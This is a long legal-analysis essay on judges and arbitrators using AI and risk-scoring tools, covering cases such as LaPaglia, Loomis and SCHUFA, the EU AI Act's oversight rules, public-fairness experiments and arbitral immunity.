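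In his petition, LaPaglia cited several signs that the arbitrator had used AI. The arbitrator had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write a short article for an aviation group, and had mentioned wanting to finish the case before a trip. His 29-page award arrived about two weeks after the last briefs, over the year-end holidays, and allegedly stated facts that were untrue or absent from the record. LaPaglia's lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a human had written one of the paragraphs, and it replied that AI had probably generated it.

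None of this is strong evidence. Someone who uses a chatbot for a club article may well write his own awards, and an experienced arbitrator can write 29 pages in two weeks. Human arbitrators also misremember facts and forget to cite the record. ChatGPT's opinion about the paragraph carries very little weight, because language models can't reliably recognize machine-written text. Together, the signs justify asking the arbitrator what he did, but a party has few ways to make him answer.

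The court dismissed the petition without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have justified vacating the award. The case is therefore not a precedent for or against AI-assisted awards. It is useful mainly as a contrast with the Québec case, where a party could prove the essential fact by looking up a citation in a legal database.

### Two federal judges who withdrew their orders

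Judges have made the same kind of mistake, with different consequences. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a defence lawyer pointed out that it misstated case outcomes and contained invented quotations. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

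Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges what had happened, and they answered in letters that he published in October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting aid. In both chambers, staff had released a draft before the usual checks.

On these accounts, the drafts went out before the normal review was complete, and neither judge had studied an AI draft and been misled by it. The cases therefore show what happens without a human check, but offer little evidence about how well such a check works.

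A judge who learns of such a mistake in time can withdraw the order and write another, as Neals and Wingate did, and the parties can usually appeal. An arbitrator's power generally ends with the final award, apart from minor corrections. Even if the arbitrator regrets the mistake, the losing party has to ask a court to cancel the whole award.

The letters are also unusual evidence. The opinions alone would have shown that somebody had been careless, but not which tool was involved or who had used it. Those facts emerged only because a senator asked about them.

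### Secretaries and clerks who write the first draft

Long before language models, judges and arbitrators signed texts that other people had drafted. Many American judges ask law clerks for first drafts of their opinions, and some arbitrators employ a tribunal secretary, who organizes the case and sometimes writes parts of the award. The law on these assistants is the obvious source of a rule about AI. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) reads the Québec ruling as holding that human assistants and AI may both help with the drafting if the decision-maker keeps responsibility for it.

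Courts have tolerated arbitrators' use of secretaries. The best-known challenge concerned awards of about $50 billion against Russia to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia claimed that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the awards, citing a linguist's analysis of the text and billing records showing that he had worked more hours than any of the arbitrators. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* recounts that the Hague Court of Appeal assumed he had contributed significantly to the drafting, but rejected the challenge because Russia had not proved that he took part in the decision itself. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the tribunal could decide how much drafting help it wanted, so long as it made the substantive decisions itself.

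English law is similar. In *P v Q* (2017), a presiding arbitrator accidentally sent one side an email meant for his secretary that asked for a reaction to a party's latest letter. The High Court refused to remove the arbitrators. The judge thought it better practice not to ask a secretary for views on the merits, because they might influence the arbitrator, but an arbitrator who hears such a view can still make up his own mind.

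The Hague court separates writing from deciding, while the Québec court treats writing reasons as part of deciding. Suppose an arbitrator decides that a claim is late, tells an assistant so, and signs the assistant's reasons without reading them closely. Under the Dutch approach, he has made the decision and the award may well stand, but on Justice Sheehan's reasoning, he has skipped the stage where he might have discovered he was wrong. The Québec approach better fits how people review drafts, but it is harder to reconcile with what clerks and secretaries have done for decades.

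Even if a court accepts the older rule, AI differs from a secretary in several ways that matter.

- A secretary usually learns the tribunal's view before drafting. Software may propose a result before the arbitrator has one, and so may anchor her.
- The parties normally know the secretary's name and can object to a conflict of interest. They may never learn that the arbitrator used a chatbot.
- An arbitrator can ask a secretary why a sentence is there and which document supports it. A language model will also give an answer, but the answer may be a plausible explanation composed afterwards.
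- A secretary who can't find a case will usually admit it, and one who invented cases would soon lose the job.

Software has some advantages over a human secretary. It has no career interests or personal ties to the law firms involved, and it can keep a complete record of each request and reply. An arbitrator can also ask it to argue the opposite side without causing offence. But the law tolerates secretaries largely because it assumes that a competent person has read the file and that the arbitrator knows how far to trust that person. Neither assumption is safe with a language model, so the older cases justify AI drafting only where the arbitrator checks the work more than she would check a trusted secretary's.

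### What the guidelines forbid

Arbitration institutions have responded with guidelines, which all oppose delegation but word the rule differently. Mondaq compares five of them.

| Body | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators | Arbitrators "should not relinquish their decision-making powers to AI" |
| American Arbitration Association and its international division | Arbitrators must not delegate their reasoned judgment and must keep authority over their own evaluation |
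| Vienna International Arbitral Centre | Arbitrators must keep full authority over the decision-making process |
| SCC Arbitration Institute (Stockholm) | AI can't replace the decision-making process, and arbitrators may not delegate the decision to it |
| Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center | An arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their personal mandate to any AI tool" |

The differences matter when an arbitrator reads a complete AI draft, agrees with it and signs. She has kept full authority, as Vienna requires, because she could have changed every word, and she has probably not relinquished her power to decide. It is less clear whether she has delegated her reasoned judgment, because she may have made the judgment herself even though the AI supplied the reasons. If writing the reasons is part of her "personal mandate", as the Québec court would presumably hold, she has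 broken the Silicon Valley rule even if she checked the draft carefully.

An arbitrator who signs a draft without reading it still complies with a rule that only concerns who has authority to decide. A rule requiring independent analysis comes closer to the real concern, but nobody can verify compliance from the award. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum amount of checking, such as reading every exhibit or opening every cited case.

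These guidelines are soft law, so they don't bind anyone unless the parties or the tribunal adopt them. A court could still use them as evidence of what parties ordinarily expect when they appoint an arbitrator without mentioning AI.

### Would consent change the answer?

The answer depends partly on which court is considering the award. A court in the place where the arbitration is legally based can annul it. Courts elsewhere decide whether to enforce it, mostly under the New York Convention, a treaty that most countries have joined. Article V(1)(d) of the convention lets a court refuse enforcement if the composition of the tribunal or the procedure was "not in accordance with the agreement of the parties". If the parties didn't agree on the point, the court applies the law of the place of arbitration. Article 34 of the Model Law contains a corresponding ground for annulment.

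Under this wording, consent matters a great deal. If both parties have agreed that software will write a first draft, an arbitrator who uses that draft is following the agreed procedure. An arbitrator who wrote everything herself might even be departing from it, though a court seems very unlikely to find that this harmed anyone.

But parties who agree to the use of an AI draft haven't agreed to go without human review. Under the AI Arbitrator's rules, for example, a human reviews and validates the preliminary decision. If she signs it unread, she breaks the agreed procedure, and the losing party has a better argument than it would under a contract that doesn't mention review. Promising human review may therefore attract customers and give a court something specific to enforce.

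The parties' consent would weaken some of the four reasons behind the Québec ruling more than others. The parties have the right to choose who decides, so they can presumably choose a person who works from AI drafts. They can probably also give up some of the benefit of having the arbitrator write the reasons herself. Secrecy of deliberations is less of an obstacle if they have approved a particular system and know where its data go. But public confidence in arbitration concerns everyone, so the two parties can't waive it.

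Article V(2)(b) of the convention similarly lets a court refuse to enforce an award that is contrary to its own country's public policy, whatever the parties agreed. Mondaq suggests that a court could do so where its country requires arbitrators to be natural persons and an AI has in effect taken over the decision. Some lawyers argue that if a contract openly appoints an AI as the arbitrator, nobody can object to the tribunal's composition, since the parties got what they chose. Enforcement could still be opposed on public policy grounds.

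Informed consent would have to cover more than the use of "technology". A party would need to know that the software produces a draft before the arbitrator forms a view, what material the software receives, and what checking the arbitrator has promised to do. Osman had to accept a procedure that its association had negotiated, so, like a consumer with a standard contract, it would have had little choice about a clause on AI drafts.

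Disclosure during the case could reduce the remaining doubt. Under Article 4 of the Model Law, a party that knows about a departure from the agreed procedure and carries on without objecting generally loses the right to object later. If an arbitrator announces at the start that she will use an AI draft and the parties don't object, her award is safer. She doesn't get this protection if she uses the draft without telling them, because the parties can't waive an objection to something they don't know about.

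### How would anyone know?

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if there were no hallucinations. The Québec case depended on five citations that anyone could check. Without them, Osman would have had an award with plausible reasons and a defensible result, and no evidence of how the arbitrator had produced it.

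Suppose two arbitrators receive the same AI draft on a late claim. One has already read the file and decided the case, and she adds the draft's citations to her own reasons without looking them up. The other hasn't read the file. He spends 20 minutes confirming that each cited case exists, then signs the draft. If the software invented a case, her award may be annulled. He would have caught the error, and his award would be almost impossible to challenge even though he never decided the case himself. A party can detect careless citation, but that is only loosely related to whether the arbitrator exercised any judgement.

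Better software will probably widen this gap. If 1,000 arbitrators signed AI drafts without reading the file, and 3% of the drafts contained an invented source, at most 30 awards would be open to the kind of proof that succeeded in Québec. If a new model reduced the share to 0.3%, the number would fall to 3. Annulments would become rarer, and arbitrators might seem to have become more careful, although all 1,000 had still not read the file.

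Other evidence is usually out of reach or weak. Billing records might show that an arbitrator spent two hours on a 3,000-page file, but one paid a fixed fee may not keep any. The style of the text proves little, and the Yukos challenge failed even though the court assumed that someone else had written significant parts of the awards. Chat logs would be much better evidence, since they could show that an arbitrator asked for a decision and pasted in the reply. But a court would have to order their disclosure, and the arbitrator could object that they are part of her deliberations. Justice Sheehan justified the ban on delegation partly by the secrecy of deliberations, which also makes a breach of the ban harder to prove.

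The duty of secrecy can also make compliance harder to prove. An arbitrator could write a dated note of her provisional view before opening an AI draft, and keep the versions that show what she changed. If someone later accused her of signing a decision made by AI, these records would be her best evidence, but the duty might prevent her from showing them to anyone.

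## Rules on the weight a judge may give: State v. Loomis and European law

A judge in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, told the defendant, Eric Loomis, that a risk score was one of his reasons for refusing probation. Loomis's appeal therefore didn't require the court to infer the use of software, as the Québec court had done from an arbitrator's false citations. It was about how much weight a judge may give a score. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge may consider the score but may not let it determine the sentence.

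### The report in Loomis's file

Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the shooting charges on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account at sentencing.

The judge then received a background report with an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. A bar chart showed high scores for Loomis, on a scale of 1 to 10, for three risks: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The assessment also listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. It didn't show how COMPAS turned the answers into scores, a method Northpointe treats as a trade secret.

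The background report warned against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway as a factor in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including under supervision), and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

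### Three due-process objections

Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and his main objection was that he couldn't check a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers and that the judge had seen the same assessment he had. Checking the answers can reveal a wrong input but not a wrong weight. If COMPAS gave an early first arrest twice the weight the data justified, the score could be wrong even if every answer was right.

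He also objected that COMPAS compares a defendant with a group, whereas a sentence should fit the individual. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but thought it could help as one factor among several. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with such a tool in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool misses. The court expected judges to use similar discretion.

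Finally, Loomis objected to the use of gender. He argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the tool only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court could not find out who was right because the formula was secret. It still accepted that including gender makes predictions more accurate, and held that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought a separate claim of unequal treatment, which might have been harder to answer.

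### Permitted uses, forbidden uses and cautions

The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score when they

- divert low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative;
- assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community;
- set the terms of probation and supervision, or respond to violations.

Under State v. Loomis, judges may not use a risk score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

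These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who finds that an offender can't live safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a single finding can involve both a permitted use of the score and a forbidden one. The court could have removed the conflict by letting judges use a low score to help keep someone out of prison, but not a high score to help put him there. Instead, it accepted that Loomis's judge had cited a high score when he ruled out probation, because other factors supported the decision.

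Every background report with a COMPAS score must now contain a written notice of the limits on its use, along with five cautions:

- the developer has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
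- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no study has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- the developer designed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court added that the notice should change as new research appears.

A judge who reads these cautions learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. If the score is 8, she doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7, treat it as a 5 or ignore it. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to clarify the rule by saying that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, which means weighing it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, which means depending on it. To apply this distinction, judges must know which of the two they are doing.

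### Can a judge tell how much the score mattered?

At a later hearing, the trial judge said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

The judge may have been right, but he had no way to check, because he had never sentenced Loomis without seeing the score. Even the Dane County trial could estimate only the average effect of a score, not whether it changed any particular defendant's result, and a judge looking back on one case has much less evidence. Anchoring can also affect people who don't believe the number, so a judge's sincere belief that he ignored it is weak evidence that he did.

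The judge's explanation also shows why this kind of score is doubtful as corroboration. He cited Loomis's poor history under supervision and then the COMPAS result, which reinforced his view. But COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, and the 21 answers included new charges or arrests on probation and repeated returns to custody while on parole. The score therefore largely reflected facts the judge had already counted.

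The requirement that other factors independently support the sentence doesn't stop a risk score from lengthening it, because those factors can usually support a wide range of sentences. Suppose a judge would have imposed four years without the score but imposes six after seeing it. If the seriousness of the crime could justify either, the six-year sentence meets the requirement even though the score added two years. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

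Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. An appeals court would then have more to review, though it still wouldn't know what the judge would have done without the score. A better method, which none of the three opinions proposes, might be for the judge to write down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS pages. This should take little extra time, since the judge has to read the rest of the file anyway.

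The best direct evidence on the cautions is the experiment described earlier, in which they did not change lay participants' bail decisions. Max Planck Law adds that the participants, who all had jury experience, didn't get better at identifying which defendants went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language or adding that machine predictions have low accuracy made essentially no difference. Judges may respond differently, and sentencing differs from bail. But anyone who defends the cautions as a way to change decisions needs evidence that they do, and the evidence so far suggests they don't.

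### The case for the ruling

Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' due-process rights. But there are good reasons to support the ruling, including how judges decide without a score. The court said officials had long made decisions about treatment and supervision by intuition or standard practice. Nobody can inspect a judge's intuition either, and a judge who thinks that men with long records usually reoffend is also reasoning from a group. Kleinberg's team found that bail judges often misjudged which defendants were risky, so excluding scores would not have guaranteed more accurate sentences.

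A ban would also have removed a possible benefit for low-risk offenders. Judges need some way to estimate risk before they can divert people from prison for being low-risk, and the court could reasonably hope that a tool would help.

The evidence on COMPAS was mixed. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found little evidence that the tool worked. A 2010 study for the same system found it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. In Florida, the news organization ProPublica found that the tool was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk than white ones, but Northpointe disputed this. The court acknowledged that it couldn't judge the science and allowed the tool's use, subject to rules that could change with the research.

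This defence would be stronger if the court had tried harder to understand the tool. According to Abrahamson, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which she called a mistake. It also set no deadline for validating the tool in Wisconsin, so judges could go on using it indefinitely with a notice that it had not been validated there.

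Few other courts have more precise rules. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that judges varied widely in how they used risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes to it. They point out that criminal justice lacks detailed rules on what such a tool should contain, who should review it and how courts should examine its use.

### When European law treats a court tool as high-risk

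The Wisconsin court regulated how judges use a score. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the provider that develops a tool and the deployer that uses it, such as a court. Of the tools the Act allows, "high-risk" systems are subject to the strictest duties.

Point 8(a) of the Act's Annex III puts court tools in this category if they are meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers tools that alternative dispute resolution bodies use in a similar way. Recital 61, which is explanatory and not binding, limits this second group to tools used in proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. The recital also excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, and states that a human must make the final decision.

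These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the law firm Arthur Cox reported an agreement in principle to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for everything in Annex III. The National Law Review reported that the amendment setting the new date entered into force on 27 July.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, human involvement wouldn't by itself change whether a tool is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the tool is for. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring a person to approve each output.

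Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool if its purpose is to

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing a file.

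The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. None is available if the tool profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or likely behaviour. COMPAS does exactly that. (The Act bans crime prediction altogether if it rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Brazil similarly prohibits its courts from using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits, according to Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, an article that is not about Pakistan's chatbot.)

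A simple checklist might fall outside the Act entirely. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, notes that some rule-based tools may not meet the legal definition of AI, although they can still substantially affect people. If a European court used a points-based tool like the Public Safety Assessment, that tool might involve fewer duties than a language model that summarizes contracts, even though its points could affect whether someone goes to jail.

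### A summarizer, a consistency checker and a draft award

How the rules apply to a summarizer depends on what it summarizes. The European Commission would exempt a search engine for published case law that also summarizes the decisions it finds. But a tool that identifies the relevant legal issues in a case and summarizes the text accordingly would probably be high-risk, and one that selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript might be too, because choosing what matters is part of judging.

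The Commission is less strict about chronologies and would not apply point 8(a) to a tool that builds a timeline from the evidence, as long as the tool doesn't evaluate the material. But in the roofing dispute imagined earlier, a timeline with no evaluative words could still cost the roofer $15,000 if it omitted the site manager's letter. A judge would probably be less suspicious of a plain list of dates than of an argument.

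A tool that compares a judge's finished decision with earlier ones could qualify for the exemption for detecting departures from past patterns. The Commission sets three conditions: the judge must have completed the assessment before the tool is used, the tool may only compare decisions and not propose a new result, and any later human review must be meaningful and cover the material behind the original decision. The tool should also explain any discrepancy, not just flag it. A tool that evaluates the judge's personal characteristics or habits is profiling the judge and loses the exemption.

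China's sentencing warnings would probably fail these conditions, because they arrive while the judgment is still a draft.

The exemption sensibly encourages judges to decide before seeing any output. But it also releases the provider from the human oversight duties, and a system that checks the judge's decision can be wrong too. A judge whose correct but unusual sentence triggers a warning may abandon it, as some participants in Agudo and colleagues' study abandoned correct answers.

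The draft-award generator is the easiest tool to classify. The Commission treats software that drafts judgments as high-risk, with no exemption even for small claims, because the draft is so close to the decision. Neither point 8(a) nor recital 61 mentions arbitration, but a binding award clearly has legal effects for the parties, so a tool that drafts awards for European arbitrators would very likely be high-risk too. Splitting the tool into separate programs for summaries, analysis and drafting would not change its classification, since the Commission would assess them together. The AAA's AI Arbitrator is divided this way, although the Act would not normally apply to an American construction dispute with no connection to Europe.

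### What Article 14 requires of the overseer

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Either way, the people overseeing the system must be able to

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
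- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

A separate provision, Article 26, requires the deployer to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

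For a draft award, the provider might show which documents the model never received, or adopt designs discussed earlier, such as hiding the draft until the arbitrator has entered a provisional view. Article 14 requires measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't prescribe a particular design.

The duty concerning automation bias is modest because it covers awareness and not behaviour. An arbitrator can know about automation bias and still approve a false finding. A provider that explained the danger in its manual and offered an override button could fairly argue that it had complied, even if arbitrators missed nine errors in ten. The better reading is that people can't oversee a system "effectively" if they regularly miss its errors, but the Article sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors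 are caught.

Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems*, fears that such guarantees will remain largely formal. Invented authorities hide how an answer was produced, and fluent writing makes lawyers less likely to question it. She therefore argues for strong restraint in using generative AI in legal work. The evidence on tools whose output is easy to check, such as California's default-judgment assistant, does not support going that far. Her concern is more convincing when AI writes complete drafts.

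### SCHUFA and the nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses the same problem by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The obvious way around this rule is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy and disclosed only general information. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court reasoned roughly as follows.

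1. "Decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
3. The score affected the woman significantly, because the lender's action drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.
4. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in her protection. The lender couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so.

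The score itself is therefore an automated decision when whoever acts on it "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 then permits it only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person scored has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person scored can also demand human intervention and contest the result.

A nominal reviewer therefore gives an organization little protection. If an employee approves every recommendation without looking into it, her signature shouldn't take the process outside Article 22, and the organization couldn't sensibly offer it as the human intervention that Article 22 provides for. The organization is in a better position if the employee examines the file and sometimes reaches a different result, but the court did not say how much independent work is enough.

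Reliance on a score is also difficult to prove. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score may be following the score, or its staff might have refused the same people anyway because of their income. The refusal rate can't show which explanation is right, just as the rate at which a judge agrees with a prediction can't show whether the judge relied on it. A court would need other evidence, such as how long staff spent on each file and what they did when the score conflicted with other facts.

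"Draws strongly" resembles Roggensack's "rely", but while a defendant who proves reliance under *Loomis* can attack the sentence, a person affected under *SCHUFA* can also make demands of whoever produced the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then balances the interests. Loomis had no comparable right to have anyone examine the formula.

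Both European cases were about private credit scores, however, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have applied the "draws strongly" test to a judge. A judge who hears both sides and writes reasons is harder to dismiss as a nominal reviewer than a loan officer is. Criminal cases mostly come under a separate directive with a similar rule. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so if the roofer and the general contractor were both companies, neither could use Article 22 against an award that an arbitrator signed unread.

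### India's draft regulations

On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published 57 draft regulations, in ten chapters, for AI in courts. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* calls them the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses in adjudication. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and only the human decision-maker is accountable. Anyone who submits AI-generated output as evidence must disclose that AI generated it, but the draft otherwise contains little about how lawyers and parties use AI.

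A month later, the same court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI as precedent. It held that AI may only assist in deciding cases and that humans must keep total control.

India's draft starts from the judge's authority, while the AI Act starts from the tool's purpose and requires the provider to make oversight possible. India's rule that AI must be subservient is easier to understand than Article 14. But like the arbitration guidelines that address only authority, it does not prevent a judge from adopting every suggestion.

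### Do oversight rules protect people or excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the bail experiments described earlier, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, because they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and to override it in the right cases. He also argues that relying on this oversight creates a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt flawed tools without fixing them.

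*Loomis* fits this argument well. COMPAS's method was secret, nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin, and its developer had not designed it for sentencing. If the court could not have pointed to the judge's discretion, it would have had to decide whether such a tool was good enough to influence a prison sentence at all. Instead, it passed these doubts on to trial judges in a written notice.

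The best reply is that oversight rules also create records and duties that people can use to test a tool. *Loomis* gives Wisconsin defence lawyers an official list of COMPAS's weaknesses to quote in court, and gives judges more reason to explain what else supported a sentence. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy and build in automatic logging, and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. It also lets people seriously affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain what role the system played. A researcher or an appeal court could use this material to find errors that no single judge would notice.

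But the logs only have to record what the system did, so they may not show what the judge would have decided alone, or whether she read anything before approving the output. Some providers will also avoid these duties by concluding that their tool is exempt. So the reply works only if someone uses the records to check the oversight, which neither *Loomis* nor Article 14 guarantees.

Green proposes making that check before an algorithm is adopted. A public body would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review its case. For a court considering software that drafts judgments, the evidence might be a trial in which judges reviewed drafts with planted errors. If they caught 60 out of 100, the court would have to justify the 40 missed errors before using the software in real cases. Such a trial would cost money and delay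 tools that might help people now waiting years for a decision. It could also show that judges miss just as many errors in their clerks' drafts, in which case the software would be no worse than what the court already accepts.

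## Who is held responsible: public judgement, blame and immunity

Green worries that human oversight creates a false sense of security, and experiments on public opinion partly support him. People accept a machine's decision more readily when a human has reviewed it, and they seem to care surprisingly little about how thorough the review was.

### A brief review satisfies most people

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave American participants short descriptions of a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a sentencing. Participants rated the procedure as fairer when a human judge ran it than when an algorithm did, a difference the researchers call the human–AI fairness gap. A hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so an algorithm that heard the parties could be rated about as fair as a human who didn't. In an exploratory analysis, the gap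 was more closely related to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than to whether the litigant had a voice.

Courts rarely let an algorithm decide alone, however. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, therefore added a hybrid procedure, in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. ACLE (2025), a seminar announcement from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, describes the design of an earlier version with more than 4,800 observations. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to assess one of these courts:

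- a robot court with no human oversight;
- a human court with no algorithm, where the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly;
- a hybrid court, where the judge had an algorithm's help and again gave the case either a thorough or a brief review.

Participants rated the robot court as less fair than the human court. They rated the hybrid court just as fair as the human one, even when the judge's review was brief.

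This is odd given the 2022 results. If people prefer human judges because they expect careful consideration, a judge who barely looks at the case should lose much of that advantage. The design may partly explain the result, since no participant compared a brief review with a thorough one, and someone who reads only about a brief review may not know what is normal. Participants may also value a human's power to say no, whether or not she uses it. That is reasonable, so their ratings don't prove that they were fooled. But in that case, high ratings show a court only that people know a human is in charge, and are poor evidence that she read the file.

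Participants in an earlier experiment on public decisions were somewhat more discerning. They rated a hybrid procedure with high human involvement as the fairest, but they rated a hybrid with low human involvement just as fair as a human deciding alone.

In the 2026 version, adding a human closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version, the gap itself was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Both differences may be because people who expect little from a human judge lose less when software replaces the judge, and gain less when a judge checks the software's work.

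Chen and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight may make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. In the earlier version they also concluded, more hopefully, that courts may be able to delegate tasks to algorithms without seeming less fair, provided a human reviews the results. Both points follow from the same finding, which implies that a court can keep public confidence with little effort whether its tool is good or bad.

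Human involvement can make people more willing to use automated recommendations while making the resulting decisions less accurate. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found both effects in an online prediction task with 292 participants.

Written reasons have a similar effect on perceptions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that giving reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer. Reasons tailored to the individual helped machine decisions more than human ones, and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between them. A language model can write tailored reasons for almost any result, including a wrong one. A party may find an award fair because an arbitrator signed it and because its reasons are detailed, although the arbitrator could have produced the same document by signing an AI draft unread.

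### Who pays for a wrong award

Suppose that in the earlier roofing dispute, the AI's draft wrongly disregards the site manager's letter and the arbitrator signs the draft. The roofer receives $40,000 instead of $55,000 and might try to recover the difference from the arbitrator, the AAA or the company that built the model.

A claim against the arbitrator would face a defense of immunity, which the law developed first for judges. American judges are almost completely immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter, without a hearing and without anyone telling the girl. The US Supreme Court held that the daughter couldn't sue him, because even grave procedural errors don't remove immunity. A judge loses immunity only for acts that aren't judicial, such as firing an employee,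 or for acts clearly outside the court's jurisdiction. Judges can still face prosecution for corruption or discipline for carelessness.

The usual justification for judicial immunity is that every case has a loser, and judges who feared lawsuits might favour whichever side was more likely to sue. Approving a risk tool's recommendation without opening the file would still be a judicial act, so a defendant jailed as a result almost certainly couldn't sue the judge.

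US courts give arbitrators similar protection, and England's Arbitration Act 1996 protects them unless they act in bad faith. An arbitrator who falsely certified that she had reviewed a draft might lose the English protection, but the roofer would have to prove what she knew and did.

The AAA is also protected, because US courts have extended arbitral immunity to institutions that administer cases, and under the association's ordinary commercial rules the parties agree that neither it nor the arbitrator is liable. Institutional immunity developed around tasks such as appointing arbitrators and sending notices. No court appears to have decided whether it covers software that an institution uses to draft the award. The AAA could argue that drafting is part of deciding, which the immunity exists to protect, but that argument would fit poorly with its public position that only the human arbitrator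 decides the case.

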